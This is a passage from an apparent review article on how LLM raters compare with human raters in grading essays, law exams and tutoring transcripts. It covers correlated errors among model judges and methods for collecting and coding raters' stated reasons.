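Raters can also notice the same thing and score it very differently, as Gemini may have done with the retells. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), a study of Thailand's bar exam, includes an answer that reached acceptable conclusions without citing Section 1023/1. One examiner considered that section decisive and gave the answer 1.0. Another thought the answer implied the section and gave it 7.0. GPT-5.4 Pro also pointed out the missing citation and gave the answer 5.5.

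A third examiner gave this answer 8.0, so the human average was 5.3. If researchers compared the models with that average, GPT-5.4 Pro's score would be almost exactly right, although no examiner gave a score near 5.3 because they disagreed about how much one omission mattered.

*RealMath-Eval* (2026), a test of LLMs that mark human solutions to mathematics problems, describes two cases in which the model named the student's key error and still gave too many marks. The human experts insisted on the rubric's required steps, while the model was lenient if the solution seemed headed in the right direction. A low coefficient in such cases comes from the raters using different standards, as it did with Raters A and C, and collecting better reasons from the model would not raise it.

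### Different criteria under similar totals

Comparing scores on separate criteria is another way to see whether a model and a human value the same things. Kay, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria. An academic had already marked each essay, and the overall marks averaged 66.1 out of 100. When GPT-4o received only the rubric and one essay at a time, its overall marks averaged 1.2 higher, which was not a statistically significant difference, but its presentation marks averaged 8 lower than the academics'. Because the overall mark is a weighted average of the seven criteria, GPT-4o must have given higher marks than the academics on some of the others.

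When GPT-4o marked all the essays in one long chat, its content marks averaged 16.1 higher than the academics', and its overall marks averaged 7.1 higher. On individual essays, across both models and all four ways of prompting them, overall marks differed from the academic's by as much as 24 and organisation marks by as much as 40. Only one academic had marked each essay, so some of this difference is ordinary disagreement that a second academic would also have shown.

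*How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment* (Jung, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared several versions of GPT-4o with two human raters who had medical expertise. Twenty-one medical students in Germany interviewed fictional patients, and the raters scored the transcripts on eight items. The intraclass correlation was 0.45 between the humans and ranged from 0.41 to 0.57 between GPT-4o and the humans. By that standard, GPT-4o could replace either human. But on a single item, whether a student's questions suggested specific causes for the symptoms, the LLM raters agreed closely with one another and poorly with the humans. Jung and colleagues think the models interpreted "suggesting specific causes" differently from the humans.

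The best evidence that a model can match humans on individual criteria comes from the German study of online research tasks by Baumartz and colleagues. The best LLM configuration could replace a human rater on most criteria without lowering agreement. They report comparable agreement on formal, structural and subject-specific criteria (economics or medicine), so the models were not only good at judging superficial features. They still recommend checking each task and criterion against human ratings before using a model, because the best configuration varied. Even when a model and a human agree on a single criterion, they may have different reasons. For example, two raters can both find an argument coherent, one because each step follows from the last and the other because the student used words such as "therefore".

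### What the scores depend on

Researchers can also look for features of the work that predict one rater's scores better than another's. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026) did this for six models from the GPT and Llama families, including GPT-5 mini and Llama 4 Scout, in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*. Compared with human raters, the models gave higher scores to short or underdeveloped essays that answered the question, and lower scores to well-developed essays with minor spelling or grammar mistakes. Every essay that humans gave the top score contained at least one such mistake.

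Agreement in this study was too low to hide many differences in reasoning. On the ASAP essays, no model's QWK with a human exceeded 0.30, while the two humans had a QWK of 0.72. The models' feedback was generally consistent with their own scores. Essays they praised more got higher scores, and essays they criticized more got lower ones. A teacher who checked a model's score against its feedback would usually find that they matched, even when a human would have given a quite different score. This consistency is weak evidence that the model applied the rubric as a human would.

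*Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) found a similar difference in how strongly scores were related to essay length. Human scores correlated with length at 0.73, compared with a median of 0.42 for the models. Controlling for length lowered the median correlation between model and human scores from 0.53 to 0.36, so part of the agreement came from a shared tendency to give longer essays higher scores. Across seven essay topics, the models agreed best with the humans where human scores depended least on length.

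OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment* compared the marks that Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash gave to psychology essays with the human marks. According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the project used 761 essays by 125 students at three universities. Length, range of vocabulary, sentence complexity and links between ideas each weakly but significantly predicted the models' marks, but had almost no relationship with the human marks. The QWK between the models' combined marks and the human marks was 0.61 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.33 at Manchester Metropolitan. OpRaise considers the Cambridge figure close to what two human markers would achieve, so models that were more sensitive to style than the human markers still came near human levels of agreement there.

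The two sets of results may differ because of the writing. A very short essay by a younger student is often undeveloped, and human raters have good reason to mark it down. University students usually write to a word or time limit, so length is a weaker sign of quality in their work. The models were also different. Whatever the cause, a programme cannot assume that all LLM raters share one bias that it can look up and correct. The results are also only correlations, and a feature can predict a rater's scores even if the rater pays no attention to it.

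OpRaise states that human marks come from reasoning and AI marks from statistical prediction, so any agreement between them doesn't come from a shared mechanism. This is an assumption about how the systems work, which comparing marks could not confirm. In the paper's focus groups, staff and students found it hard to tell AI feedback from human feedback when the researchers limited the AI feedback to the length of the human feedback. An AI can therefore give feedback that reads like a lecturer's even when its mark depends on different things from the lecturer's.

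### Can a different reason be just as good?

Henkel and colleagues suggest that the models in their study may have noticed valid signs of comprehension that teachers do not usually consider. The pregnancy example shows that this can happen, since both omissions matter and neither rater was wrong. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reports further support from Rüdian and colleagues (2025), in whose study a human assessor approved 90.1% of GPT-4's comments on aspects of students' work that the instructor had not mentioned.

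Approval shows that a comment was acceptable, but a comment can be true and still be a poor reason for a score. If a rubric is for argument, a correct remark about a missing comma should not affect the score. A model's reasons can also be partly right. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* describes another study, in which instructors examined 30 LLM explanations of errors in beginners' programs. Of these, 28 identified at least one real error, but only 10 were free of mistakes and omissions.

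The human's reason is not always the better one. If human raters give long essays high scores partly because they are long, a model that gives less weight to length might measure writing ability more accurately, and its lower agreement with them would count in its favour. Comparing a model's rationale with a human's shows that the two raters differ, but someone still has to decide which reason fits the rubric.

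Sometimes it is easy to tell that a model's reason is worse than a human's. The o3-mini model's reason for preferring answer B was worse than the expert's because it would have applied equally to a false label, so the model chose correctly only because B's label was true. Raters A and B were in a similar position with their first batch of essays, where strong arguments and strong language usually occurred together.

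Wang and colleagues tested whether rewarding better reasons leads to better verdicts. They trained two copies of the same model to choose between answers. One copy was rewarded whenever its choice matched the human's. The other was also rewarded only for matching choices, but the size of the reward depended on how well its reasons matched the expert's. During training, the two copies matched the human choices about equally often, but their reasons diverged. Rationale consistency, which was 0.25 in the original model, fell to 0.21 in the copy trained on choices alone and rose to 0.37 in the other. In the copy trained on choices alone, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% before training to 62%.

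The copy trained on reasons then did better on new tests. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons involving knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, it chose the better answer 82.0% of the time, compared with 75.7% for the other copy. The gap was larger for a smaller model, at 79.1% against 70.0%. Some of the gain may come from more detailed feedback during training, whatever its content. Still, of two raters with almost the same agreement on familiar material, the one with more human-like reasons did better on new material.

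Acting on the LLM rater's reason can leave the human's objection unaddressed, even when the two reasons are equally valid. A developer who revised the pregnancy answer based on the LLM rater's reason would add advice about painful contractions and preeclampsia. The answer would still lack a warning against weights that could drop on the abdomen, which was the clinician's objection.

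## When language models agree with one another

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often check one LLM rater against another instead. But language models often make the same mistakes, so if models from three companies all give an essay a 4, they may all be wrong. Their agreement would support the score well if they made their mistakes independently, because three independent raters seldom make the same mistake about the same essay. Kappa's correction for chance does not remove the agreement that shared mistakes produce.

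### How a shared error raises kappa

Suppose 50 of 100 essays should pass. Two LLM raters each pass all 50, but also pass 20 of the 50 that should fail, perhaps because fluent writing hides the lack of an argument. Each model judges 80 essays correctly, and its agreement with the correct verdicts is κ = 0.60.

The models' κ with each other depends on whether they wrongly pass the same essays. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the share of bad items that two raters both accept:

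share = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of weak essays that the first and second models pass, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Both shares are 0.4, so 16% of the weak essays get a pass from both models if ρ = 0, and 40% do if ρ = 1.

| Correlation between errors | Weak essays that both models pass | Observed agreement | κ between the models | Share of jointly passed essays that are weak |
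|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 14 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 22% |
| 1 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 29% |

Each model passes 70 essays in every row, so expected agreement is always 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The chance correction uses only these pass rates, so it does not change with how much the errors overlap. As the overlap grows, κ rises from 0.43 to 1.00, although neither model becomes more accurate. An essay that both pass also becomes more likely to be weak.

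When their errors are independent, the models agree with each other less (0.43) than with the correct verdicts (0.60). If LLM raters agree with each other more than with a human reference, either they share errors or the reference contains errors.

### Three models diagnose students' mistakes

*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in transcripts of online mathematics tutoring. Two researchers and three models labeled the reason for a student's error in each of 100 excerpts. The options were uncertainty, using information from a different problem, choosing the wrong operation, a conceptual gap (a wrong mathematical idea) and a procedural slip (a mistake in carrying out the right method). A sixth label, "not applicable", was for excerpts with too little information for a diagnosis.

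The models were GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Each received the full codebook and 17 worked examples and labeled every excerpt three times. The label it gave most often was taken as its final label. The researchers labeled the excerpts independently and then settled their disagreements without seeing the models' labels.

| Raters compared | κ |
|---|---|
| GPT and Gemini | 0.781 |
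| GPT and Claude | 0.770 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.755 |
| Gemini and the human reference | 0.597 |
| Claude and the human reference | 0.559 |
| GPT and the human reference | 0.524 |
| Majority vote of the models and the human reference | 0.568 |
| The two researchers before discussion | 0.588 |

Krippendorff's alpha for the three models was 0.769. On Landis and Koch's scale, the models had "substantial" agreement with one another and "moderate" agreement with the humans. The researchers had set a benchmark of κ = 0.70 in advance. A team that compared only the models would have met that benchmark and might have used the labels.

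The majority vote did no better than the best single model, because a vote removes only mistakes that most voters do not share. More computation did not help either. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 0.594 with maximum reasoning.

For each human label other than "conceptual gap", the models' most common error was to choose "conceptual gap" instead. The models also withheld a diagnosis less often than the humans did, labelling 9–10% of the excerpts "not applicable", compared with the humans' 21%. When the humans withheld a diagnosis, 35% of the models' labels were "conceptual gap".

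In one such excerpt, the student said that 6 divided by 2 is 3, started on 6 divided by 8 and said "so we carry the 2" before the transcript became unclear. The final answer is missing, so the text doesn't show what went wrong. The researchers declined to diagnose the error, but all three models chose "conceptual gap". A tutoring program that acted on this label might reteach an idea the student already understood.

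### Could the human labels be at fault?

The human labels may not be a reliable reference. The two researchers initially disagreed on 29 of the 100 excerpts, and their κ of 0.588 was about the same as the models' agreement with the labels the researchers settled on after discussion. Perhaps the models read the transcripts consistently and the humans did not. The comparison also favoured the models in one respect, because taking the most frequent of three labels removes some random variation, while each researcher labelled an excerpt only once before the discussion.

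If models and humans were diagnosing the same thing and differed only through independent random errors, classical test theory predicts that agreement between a model and one human would be roughly √(0.769 × 0.588) = 0.67. The observed values were 0.52 to 0.60. The labels that researchers settled on through discussion should also be more reliable than one researcher's, which would raise the expected agreement. Random human error therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But the formula is for correlations, not kappas with six unordered labels, and the 95% confidence intervals for Gemini and Claude both include 0.67.

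The models' preference for "conceptual gap" is also weaker evidence than it seems. That label was the most common in the human reference, so if the humans mislabeled some excerpts, many of those would really have been conceptual gaps. The difference in withheld diagnoses is more convincing, because humans and models had the same instruction about insufficient evidence, and it clearly applies to the student who was cut off. But this one case does not show that the humans were right about the others.

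The smaller categories support few conclusions. The reference contained 45 conceptual gaps, 21 excerpts marked "not applicable", 14 cases of uncertainty, 8 of using another problem's information, and 6 each of procedural slips and wrong operations. The models called procedural slips conceptual gaps in 61% of their verdicts on those slips, or 11 of 18 verdicts on six excerpts. Cohn and colleagues also deliberately chose more excerpts from categories that were hard to tell apart, so their figures do not estimate how often the models would be wrong in ordinary lessons.

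A better test of the objection would use only the 71 excerpts on which the researchers agreed from the start. If the models diagnosed too many conceptual gaps there too, the disputed human labels could not be the reason.

### Three contested answers in a law exam

The study of Thailand's bar exam seems at first to show that models are steadier than people. Three trained examiners and three models (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) scored the same 15 answers from 0 to 10. All six had the question, the official answer and the grading regulation. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* reports an average pairwise weighted kappa of 0.71 among the models and 0.47 among the examiners. Most of the difference comes from three answers:

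| Answers | Alpha among the examiners | Alpha among the models |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| The 12 uncontested answers | 0.73 | 0.79 |

The three contested answers, including the one described earlier, all reached the right conclusion without citing Section 1023/1. Under the regulation, a correct conclusion earns 0–1 with unusable reasoning, 5–6 with acceptable reasoning and 7–8 with good reasoning, but the regulation does not specify how to treat a missing citation. One examiner gave the three answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. All three models noticed the omission every time and gave the answers between 5.5 and 7.

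On the other 12 answers, the models were hardly more consistent than the examiners. The two more lenient examiners by themselves had an alpha of 0.76 on all 15 answers, almost the same as the models. The examiners had not discussed their standards beforehand, and a short meeting to do so might have removed much of the disagreement. The figures are also imprecise because there were so few answers, with a 95% interval for the examiners' alpha from −0.09 to 0.71.

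The researchers then had 23 more models score the same answers. Of the 26 models, 22 averaged at least 5 on the contested answers and three averaged between 3 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, which averaged 2.33, came close to the strict examiner, and it still gave one of the answers 5.5. If a third of all examiners were strict, the chance of finding no strict one among 26 chosen at random would be less than 1 in 30,000. But three examiners are too few to show how common strictness is. If only one examiner in ten were strict, the chance would be about 6%.

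Some of the models' agreement came from the documents they shared. Alpha among the first three models fell from 0.77 to 0.57 without the regulation and to 0.47 without the official answer. The 22 lenient models also did not all reason alike. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the contested answers 7.5 to 8. Its explanations described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete, but it still chose the band for good reasoning because the conclusion was correct. The first three models instead gave credit for the legal analysis and deducted some for the missing section.

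Consistency helps candidates, who might otherwise get a 1 or a 7 depending on who reads their answer. But the models' agreement cannot show which reading of the regulation is right, and neither can choosing a model for its agreement with the examiners' average. Two of the three examiners were lenient, so this method would tend to reject a strict model, and the selected model's high coefficient would seem to confirm the lenient reading.

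### How many independent votes is a panel worth?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much information a panel of models adds. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A model made an error if its label differed from the majority label of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ̄, was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of raters:

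n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

At a correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of models would be worth no more than 1/0.391 ≈ 2.6 independent votes. The nine models were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Independent raters with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous pairs.

People are not fully independent either, because some items are hard for everyone. Kohli estimates that ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on three collections of this kind, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the correct label is the human majority, and the human figures come from simulated panels. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among models from three companies, compared with a typical range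 of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so different questions may account for part of the gap.

The number of effective votes also depends on what the votes are used for. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were worth about two effective votes for picking the majority label, and 2.3 to 3.8 human labels for estimating how human opinion was divided.

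Using models from different companies does not reliably prevent shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the panel's value to 1.94 votes. Gorbett and colleagues used simple classifiers to read judgments of true and false claims from models' internal activity. With one method, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. More accurate models may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more similar.

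A different kind of system can make the same errors as LLM raters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three LLM raters with Jev, a classifier that gives a probability for each possible score and writes no explanation. On Jev's most confident errors from seven sets of human-scored material, the LLM raters gave the same wrong score as Jev in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. On essays by English learners, the systems agreed more with one another (average QWK 0.38) than with the human scores (0.18).

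Some of these "errors" may reflect a different standard. Human raters put 36% of the essay scores in the top two levels, while none of the systems in this comparison put more than 4.2% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the humans followed scoring conventions that were missing from the systems' rubric. The systems would then be stricter, like Rater C. Not every system has to show this pattern, since another classifier, Perplexity's Decider, matched the human essay scores 51.0% of the time, almost as often as the human raters matched one another (51.4%).

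A question can also mislead everyone in the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, which is a good reason not to rely on the vote. But the 87% figure does not show that models think more alike than people, because a tempting wrong option might attract law students too.

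Some evidence suggests that models share reasons as well as scores. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts and models assessed research papers on microbes and cancer. Most of the models' ratings of the strength of evidence were within one level of the experts' consensus. But the models tended to list the same limitations as one another, while the experts listed different, complementary ones. A second model might therefore not add a new criticism of a paper, although a second expert probably would.

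### When one model validates another

Shared errors matter even more when a model checks another model's work. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, call this "circular validation" and warn that it can give a false sense of accuracy. The risk is greatest when both models come from the same family. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* gives the example of a GPT model that approves clinical text because it cannot recognise the mistakes GPT models make.

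*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models check feedback that models had written about 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Human experts judged about 7.5% of the feedback invalid. Most of the fourteen models that checked it accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback, so about 6% of the feedback it accepted would still be invalid, a small improvement on 7.5%.

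Even if the models' errors had been independent, with each of the 14 models catching 25% of the invalid feedback, a majority vote would have caught only about 4% of it. Voting helps when most raters are usually right about the kind of item in question, but these models shared a tendency to approve. Rejecting feedback when at least four models objected worked better and caught 30.9%, but the researchers needed human labels to choose that threshold. The models are now old, so newer ones may catch more.

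A benchmark can also rely on agreement between models to defend answers that no person has checked. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) uses reference answers written by an LLM and argues that if one had been wrong, at least one leading model would have given a different answer and received a low score. This check would catch an error peculiar to one model, but not one that all the leading models shared. The paper also argues that wrong reference answers affect all models equally and so do not distort the rankings. That is true only if the models are equally likely to share the error, because a model that repeats it gains marks and a model that answers correctly loses them.

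Human data do not always provide an independent check on the models. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) compares LLM ratings of how exposed jobs are to AI with workers' own reports of using AI. The ratings and the reports may both reflect the same public account of which jobs AI affects, which would raise the agreement between them. Adding more models to the panel could not reveal this. People who see a model's label before choosing their own can also repeat its mistakes. Thomas and colleagues cite research in which showing annotators a model's labels made them less accurate when the model was wrong.

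Researchers can detect some shared errors without human labels. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could establish that at least 11% were. The check misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

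## Collecting and comparing raters' reasons

A researcher who wants to know why two raters gave the same score can ask them. This involves choosing which scored works to ask about, collecting the reasons, coding them and comparing the codes with the scores. Raters may not report the reasons that actually led to the score, so researchers also need evidence on how far to trust them. (Some checks need no stated reasons, because they change the work and see whether the score changes.)

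### Choosing the works

Most projects examine reasons only where raters disagree. Jiang, Corrigan and colleagues describe a typical procedure in *Bridging Human and Machine Perspectives*. Two researchers and GPT-4o labelled ten segments of interviews with artists by whether the speaker described a meaningful relationship built on a shared interest in the arts. After each round, the researchers discussed the segments with conflicting labels and revised the definition and the prompt. They stopped after three rounds, when all the labels matched. The procedure included no check that matching labels were given for the same reasons.

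Agreement was lower on 100 new segments, where the published results imply that GPT-4o matched the researchers' combined labels 80 to 82 times (κ of 0.60 to 0.64). The earlier agreement on ten much-discussed segments was therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o and the researchers shared a definition.

A better sample includes many works that the raters scored the same. If two raters match on 80 of 100 essays, a researcher could examine all 20 mismatches and 40 randomly chosen matches. Each of those 40 should then count twice in any estimate for the whole set. The matches should come from every score level, because raters have more faults to choose from in a weak essay than in a strong one.

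The sample also has to be large enough to estimate how often raters give the same score for different reasons. If their reasons differ for 4 of 10 matching scores, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 17% to 69%. For 40 of 100, it runs from 31% to 50%. Even if the reasons agree for all 20 matching scores in a sample, the true share with different reasons could be as high as 14%.

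All the raters need to explain their scores for the same works. Alghannam (2017), in *Teacher Rating of Class Essays Written by Students of English*, recorded six teachers thinking aloud over 39 essays by their own students. The recordings showed how teachers use what they know about a student, but each essay had only one rater, so the study could not show whether teachers reach the same score for different reasons. If one rater is an LLM, researchers should also collect reasons from at least two humans, which Henkel and colleagues did not do in their study of story retells.

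### Ways of collecting reasons

A think-aloud protocol can show that a rater considered and dropped a criterion, hesitated between two scores, or made a decision before the end of the essay. Alghannam asked teachers to say everything they were thinking but not to explain or justify it. Each teacher practised on a real essay, because arithmetic and word puzzles had not worked as a warm-up in the pilot. Alghannam stayed in the room and prompted anyone who was silent for more than ten seconds.

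Think-aloud studies take a lot of work from both raters and researchers. Alghannam planned one session of up to two hours per teacher, but most needed two sessions because they found it hard to think aloud for long. The study was meant to include ten teachers, but three withdrew and another could not think aloud usefully. Transcripts also take a long time to code. Alghannam cites a 1990 study by Cumming in which raters averaged 32 coded comments per essay, and Lumley's raters made about 39 per text. At 35 comments per essay, four raters who each scored 50 essays would produce 7,000 comments.

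Raters can also score as usual and then recall what they were thinking while a recording of the session is played back. This doesn't disturb the scoring and suits speaking tests, where a rater who talks while scoring may miss part of the answer. It takes about twice as long as scoring alone, and raters may forget a passing doubt or describe their thinking as more orderly than it was. Gass and Mackey, whom Alghannam cites, advise holding the recall session within two days and preferably within 24 hours. Alghannam instead interviewed teachers immediately after each essay, with the essay in front of them but no recording.

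Written rationales take less effort to collect and can cover far more works. Writing them still takes much longer than scoring alone, and *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the main reason most collections of human labels contain no explanations. Raters usually write a rationale after choosing the score and know that someone may read it, so they have good reason to use the rubric's wording. If Lumley's Rater 3 had written her reasons down, she might have included her remark about spelling, but not her apparent objection to the text's length.

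A structured form can make written reasons easier to compare. Jiang and colleagues use the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which has three main parts:

- **Claim:** the label or score.
- **Grounds:** the evidence for it, such as a passage in the text.
- **Warrant:** the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

In one interview, an artist described a friendship with a school janitor who shared an interest in poetry. GPT-4o labelled the segment as a relationship formed through the arts, but both researchers had missed it. They first disagreed about whether it should count, then accepted the model's reasoning and widened their definition, which had covered only youth arts programmes. In another case, two mentors had bonded over their passion for arts mentoring. The researchers counted this, but GPT-4o did not, because it treated a passion for mentoring as different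 from a passion for art. The researchers and the model relied on the same evidence (grounds) but interpreted it by different rules (warrants). This time the researchers kept their view and changed the prompt.

Jiang and colleagues use the form to resolve disagreements, but it would be just as useful when scores match. If two graders quoted the same paragraph to support the same score, only their warrants would show that they valued different things in it. A completed form can still contain an unsound argument. GPT-4o counted a friendship from a soccer camp because the two people shared a passion, although it had nothing to do with the arts.

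Interviews let researchers ask what a rater means by a word such as "organisation", but they take time and the answers depend on the questions. General questions can make raters seem more alike than they are. Alghannam gave the teachers cards naming seven features of writing, such as cohesion and grammar, and asked how important each was. Their general views of good writing did not vary much, but they differed more in the criteria they emphasised when rating essays. Researchers who interview raters about matching scores should therefore ask about particular essays.

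Group discussion shows which reasons raters will defend and where a rubric can be read in two ways. It takes less time per essay than separate interviews, but raters influence one another and can quickly adopt a senior colleague's reason. Raters should write down their own reasons before they meet so that the researcher can learn why each rater gave the score, as well as what the group could agree to say.

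### Coding the reasons

The next step is to divide each transcript or rationale into single thoughts and code them. Researchers can use an existing scheme, such as the one Cumming and colleagues published in 2002 for the decisions raters make while scoring essays. Barkaoui (2007), in *Rating scale impact on EFL essay marking*, used it to study four teachers who scored essays with two kinds of scale. The teachers used similar processes with both scales, and how they made decisions varied mainly from teacher to teacher. A coding scheme therefore needs enough detail to show how raters differ.

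In the study of Thailand's bar exam, two examiners' comments on the answer that did not cite Section 1023/1 show why the criterion alone is not enough. According to *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, the examiner who gave it 1.0 wrote that the conclusion was acceptable, but that the answer omitted the decisive section, relied on Section 1023 alone, and did not explain the good-faith exception. The examiner who gave it 7.0 wrote that the conclusion was correct, that the reasoning supported it, and that the missing section was implicit. A coder who recorded only the topics would give both comments the codes "correct conclusion" and "section not named", which would not explain the six-point gap.

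It therefore helps to record four things about each comment:

- the criterion it concerns
- whether it is praise or criticism
- how much it seems to have affected the score
- whether it uses the rubric's wording, the rater's own words or information from outside the work, such as knowledge of the student

The researcher can then compare reasons with scores. Suppose two raters both gave ten essays a 4, and coders recorded the criteria that seemed to decide each score. The raters' comments were all favourable.

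| Essay | First rater's reasons | Second rater's reasons | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argument | Argument | Same |
| 2 | Argument, organisation | Argument, organisation | Same |
| 3 | Organisation | Organisation | Same |
| 4 | Argument, organisation | Argument, grammar | Overlapping |
| 5 | Argument, evidence | Evidence | Overlapping |
| 6 | Organisation, vocabulary | Organisation, grammar | Overlapping |
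| 7 | Argument | Grammar | Different |
| 8 | Argument | Grammar, vocabulary | Different |
| 9 | Argument, evidence | Grammar | Different |
| 10 | Organisation | Vocabulary | Different |

The raters gave the same reasons for three essays, overlapping reasons for three and different reasons for four. These counts depend on the coding scheme. If the researcher merges argument, evidence and organisation into "content", and grammar and vocabulary into "language", the counts become five, one and four. The raters' reasons differ on the same four essays under both schemes, so this is the most secure finding.

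Some reasons will match by chance because raters mention the same few criteria repeatedly. To estimate how many, the researcher can shuffle the second rater's reasons among the ten essays. The two raters would then share at least one reason on 3.8 essays on average, compared with the six observed. Applying the kappa formula to these proportions gives (0.60 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.35. Hua and colleagues' study of embeddings had no such baseline.

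Also comparing raters' reasons on essays they scored differently helps to separate differences in severity from differences in criteria, since raters can give the same reasons and still differ in how strict they are.

### Who checks the coders?

Coding the reasons raises the same problem, because the coders are raters too and usually report their agreement as a kappa. Wolfe's two coders agreed closely, but they could still have understood a word such as "organisation" differently.

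Coding errors also tend to make raters look less alike. Suppose two raters give the same single reason for each essay, but coders misclassify each reason 10% of the time, independently. Both codes will be right for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the essays, so up to 19% of the pairs of codes will wrongly show different reasons.

Using an LLM to judge the reasons does not solve this. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) had LLMs assess passages meant to explain the outcomes of cases at the European Court of Human Rights. Most of the models reached only "fair" agreement with a legal expert about whether the passages were sufficient, and with 30 documents, the confidence intervals were too wide to make even that result reliable. The LLMs also often disagreed with each other about the same document.

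However, researchers do not need an endless series of coders, because deciding whether a comment mentions grammar takes much less interpretation than deciding how good an essay is. Readers can also check the coders' decisions if researchers publish the comments next to the codes. Coders should not know the scores or which rater made each comment, because matching scores might lead them to code the reasons as similar.

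Researchers can also test whether doubtful codes matter. In the ten essays, suppose that the second rater's comments on essays 7 and 8, coded as grammar, could also be about the argument. The raters' reasons would then differ on between two and four essays. If the researcher would retrain the raters in either case, the ambiguity doesn't need to be resolved. If two would be acceptable and four would not, the researcher should ask the raters what they meant.

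### Does thinking aloud change the score?

Raters' comments may be incomplete even when they are coded perfectly, and asking for them may affect the scoring. Barkaoui tested both possibilities in *Think-aloud protocols in research on essay rating* (2011). Twenty-five raters, 11 novices and 14 experienced, scored 12 essays silently and then 12 others while thinking aloud. They did this in two phases, one with a scale that gave a single overall score and the other with a scale that scored five qualities.

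Nine of the 25 raters said they had been unable to put all their thoughts into words. Most of those who considered this impossible were experienced, perhaps because they make many judgments too quickly to describe. So grammar may have influenced a score even if the rater doesn't mention it.

Raters who were severe when silent were usually severe when thinking aloud, with a correlation of 0.83. But 10 of 50 comparisons between raters and conditions showed a statistically significant shift in severity, when chance alone would produce about two or three at the 5% level. The raters' scores were also slightly less consistent on average when they thought aloud. Nineteen of the 25 believed thinking aloud had not affected their scores, but at least some may have been mistaken.

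Thinking aloud may not have caused all of these changes. The raters always scored silently first, they scored different essays in the two conditions, and none of them had used the scales before. Barkaoui treats the results as hypotheses for further research.

Thinking aloud may change raters' criteria, which matters more for a study of reasons than a small shift in severity. Six raters said it had changed theirs. Barkaoui suggests that reading aloud makes it easier to notice small errors but harder to understand the essay as a whole. If so, think-aloud studies may overstate how much attention raters pay to grammar in ordinary scoring and understate how much they pay to the argument.

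A partial remedy is to have raters score some works silently and compare those scores with the ones they give while thinking aloud. Lumley asked his four raters to score 24 texts as they normally would before they began thinking aloud. This comparison can reveal a change in severity, but not a change in criteria that doesn't affect the scores. The number of comments about a feature is also a poor guide to its influence on the score, since a rater may mention spelling five times and still decide the score on one remark about the argument. This may help explain why Davis saw no obvious relationship between raters' comments and their scoring patterns.

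### How far to trust a model's rationale

Asking an LLM for reasons can change its scores too. When *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) told LLM raters to give a verdict without an explanation, their judgments generally became less consistent. But *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which asking for explanations made predictions worse. Researchers should therefore take the rationale and the score from the same run, because a rater asked for explanations in a separate run may behave differently from the one they are evaluating.

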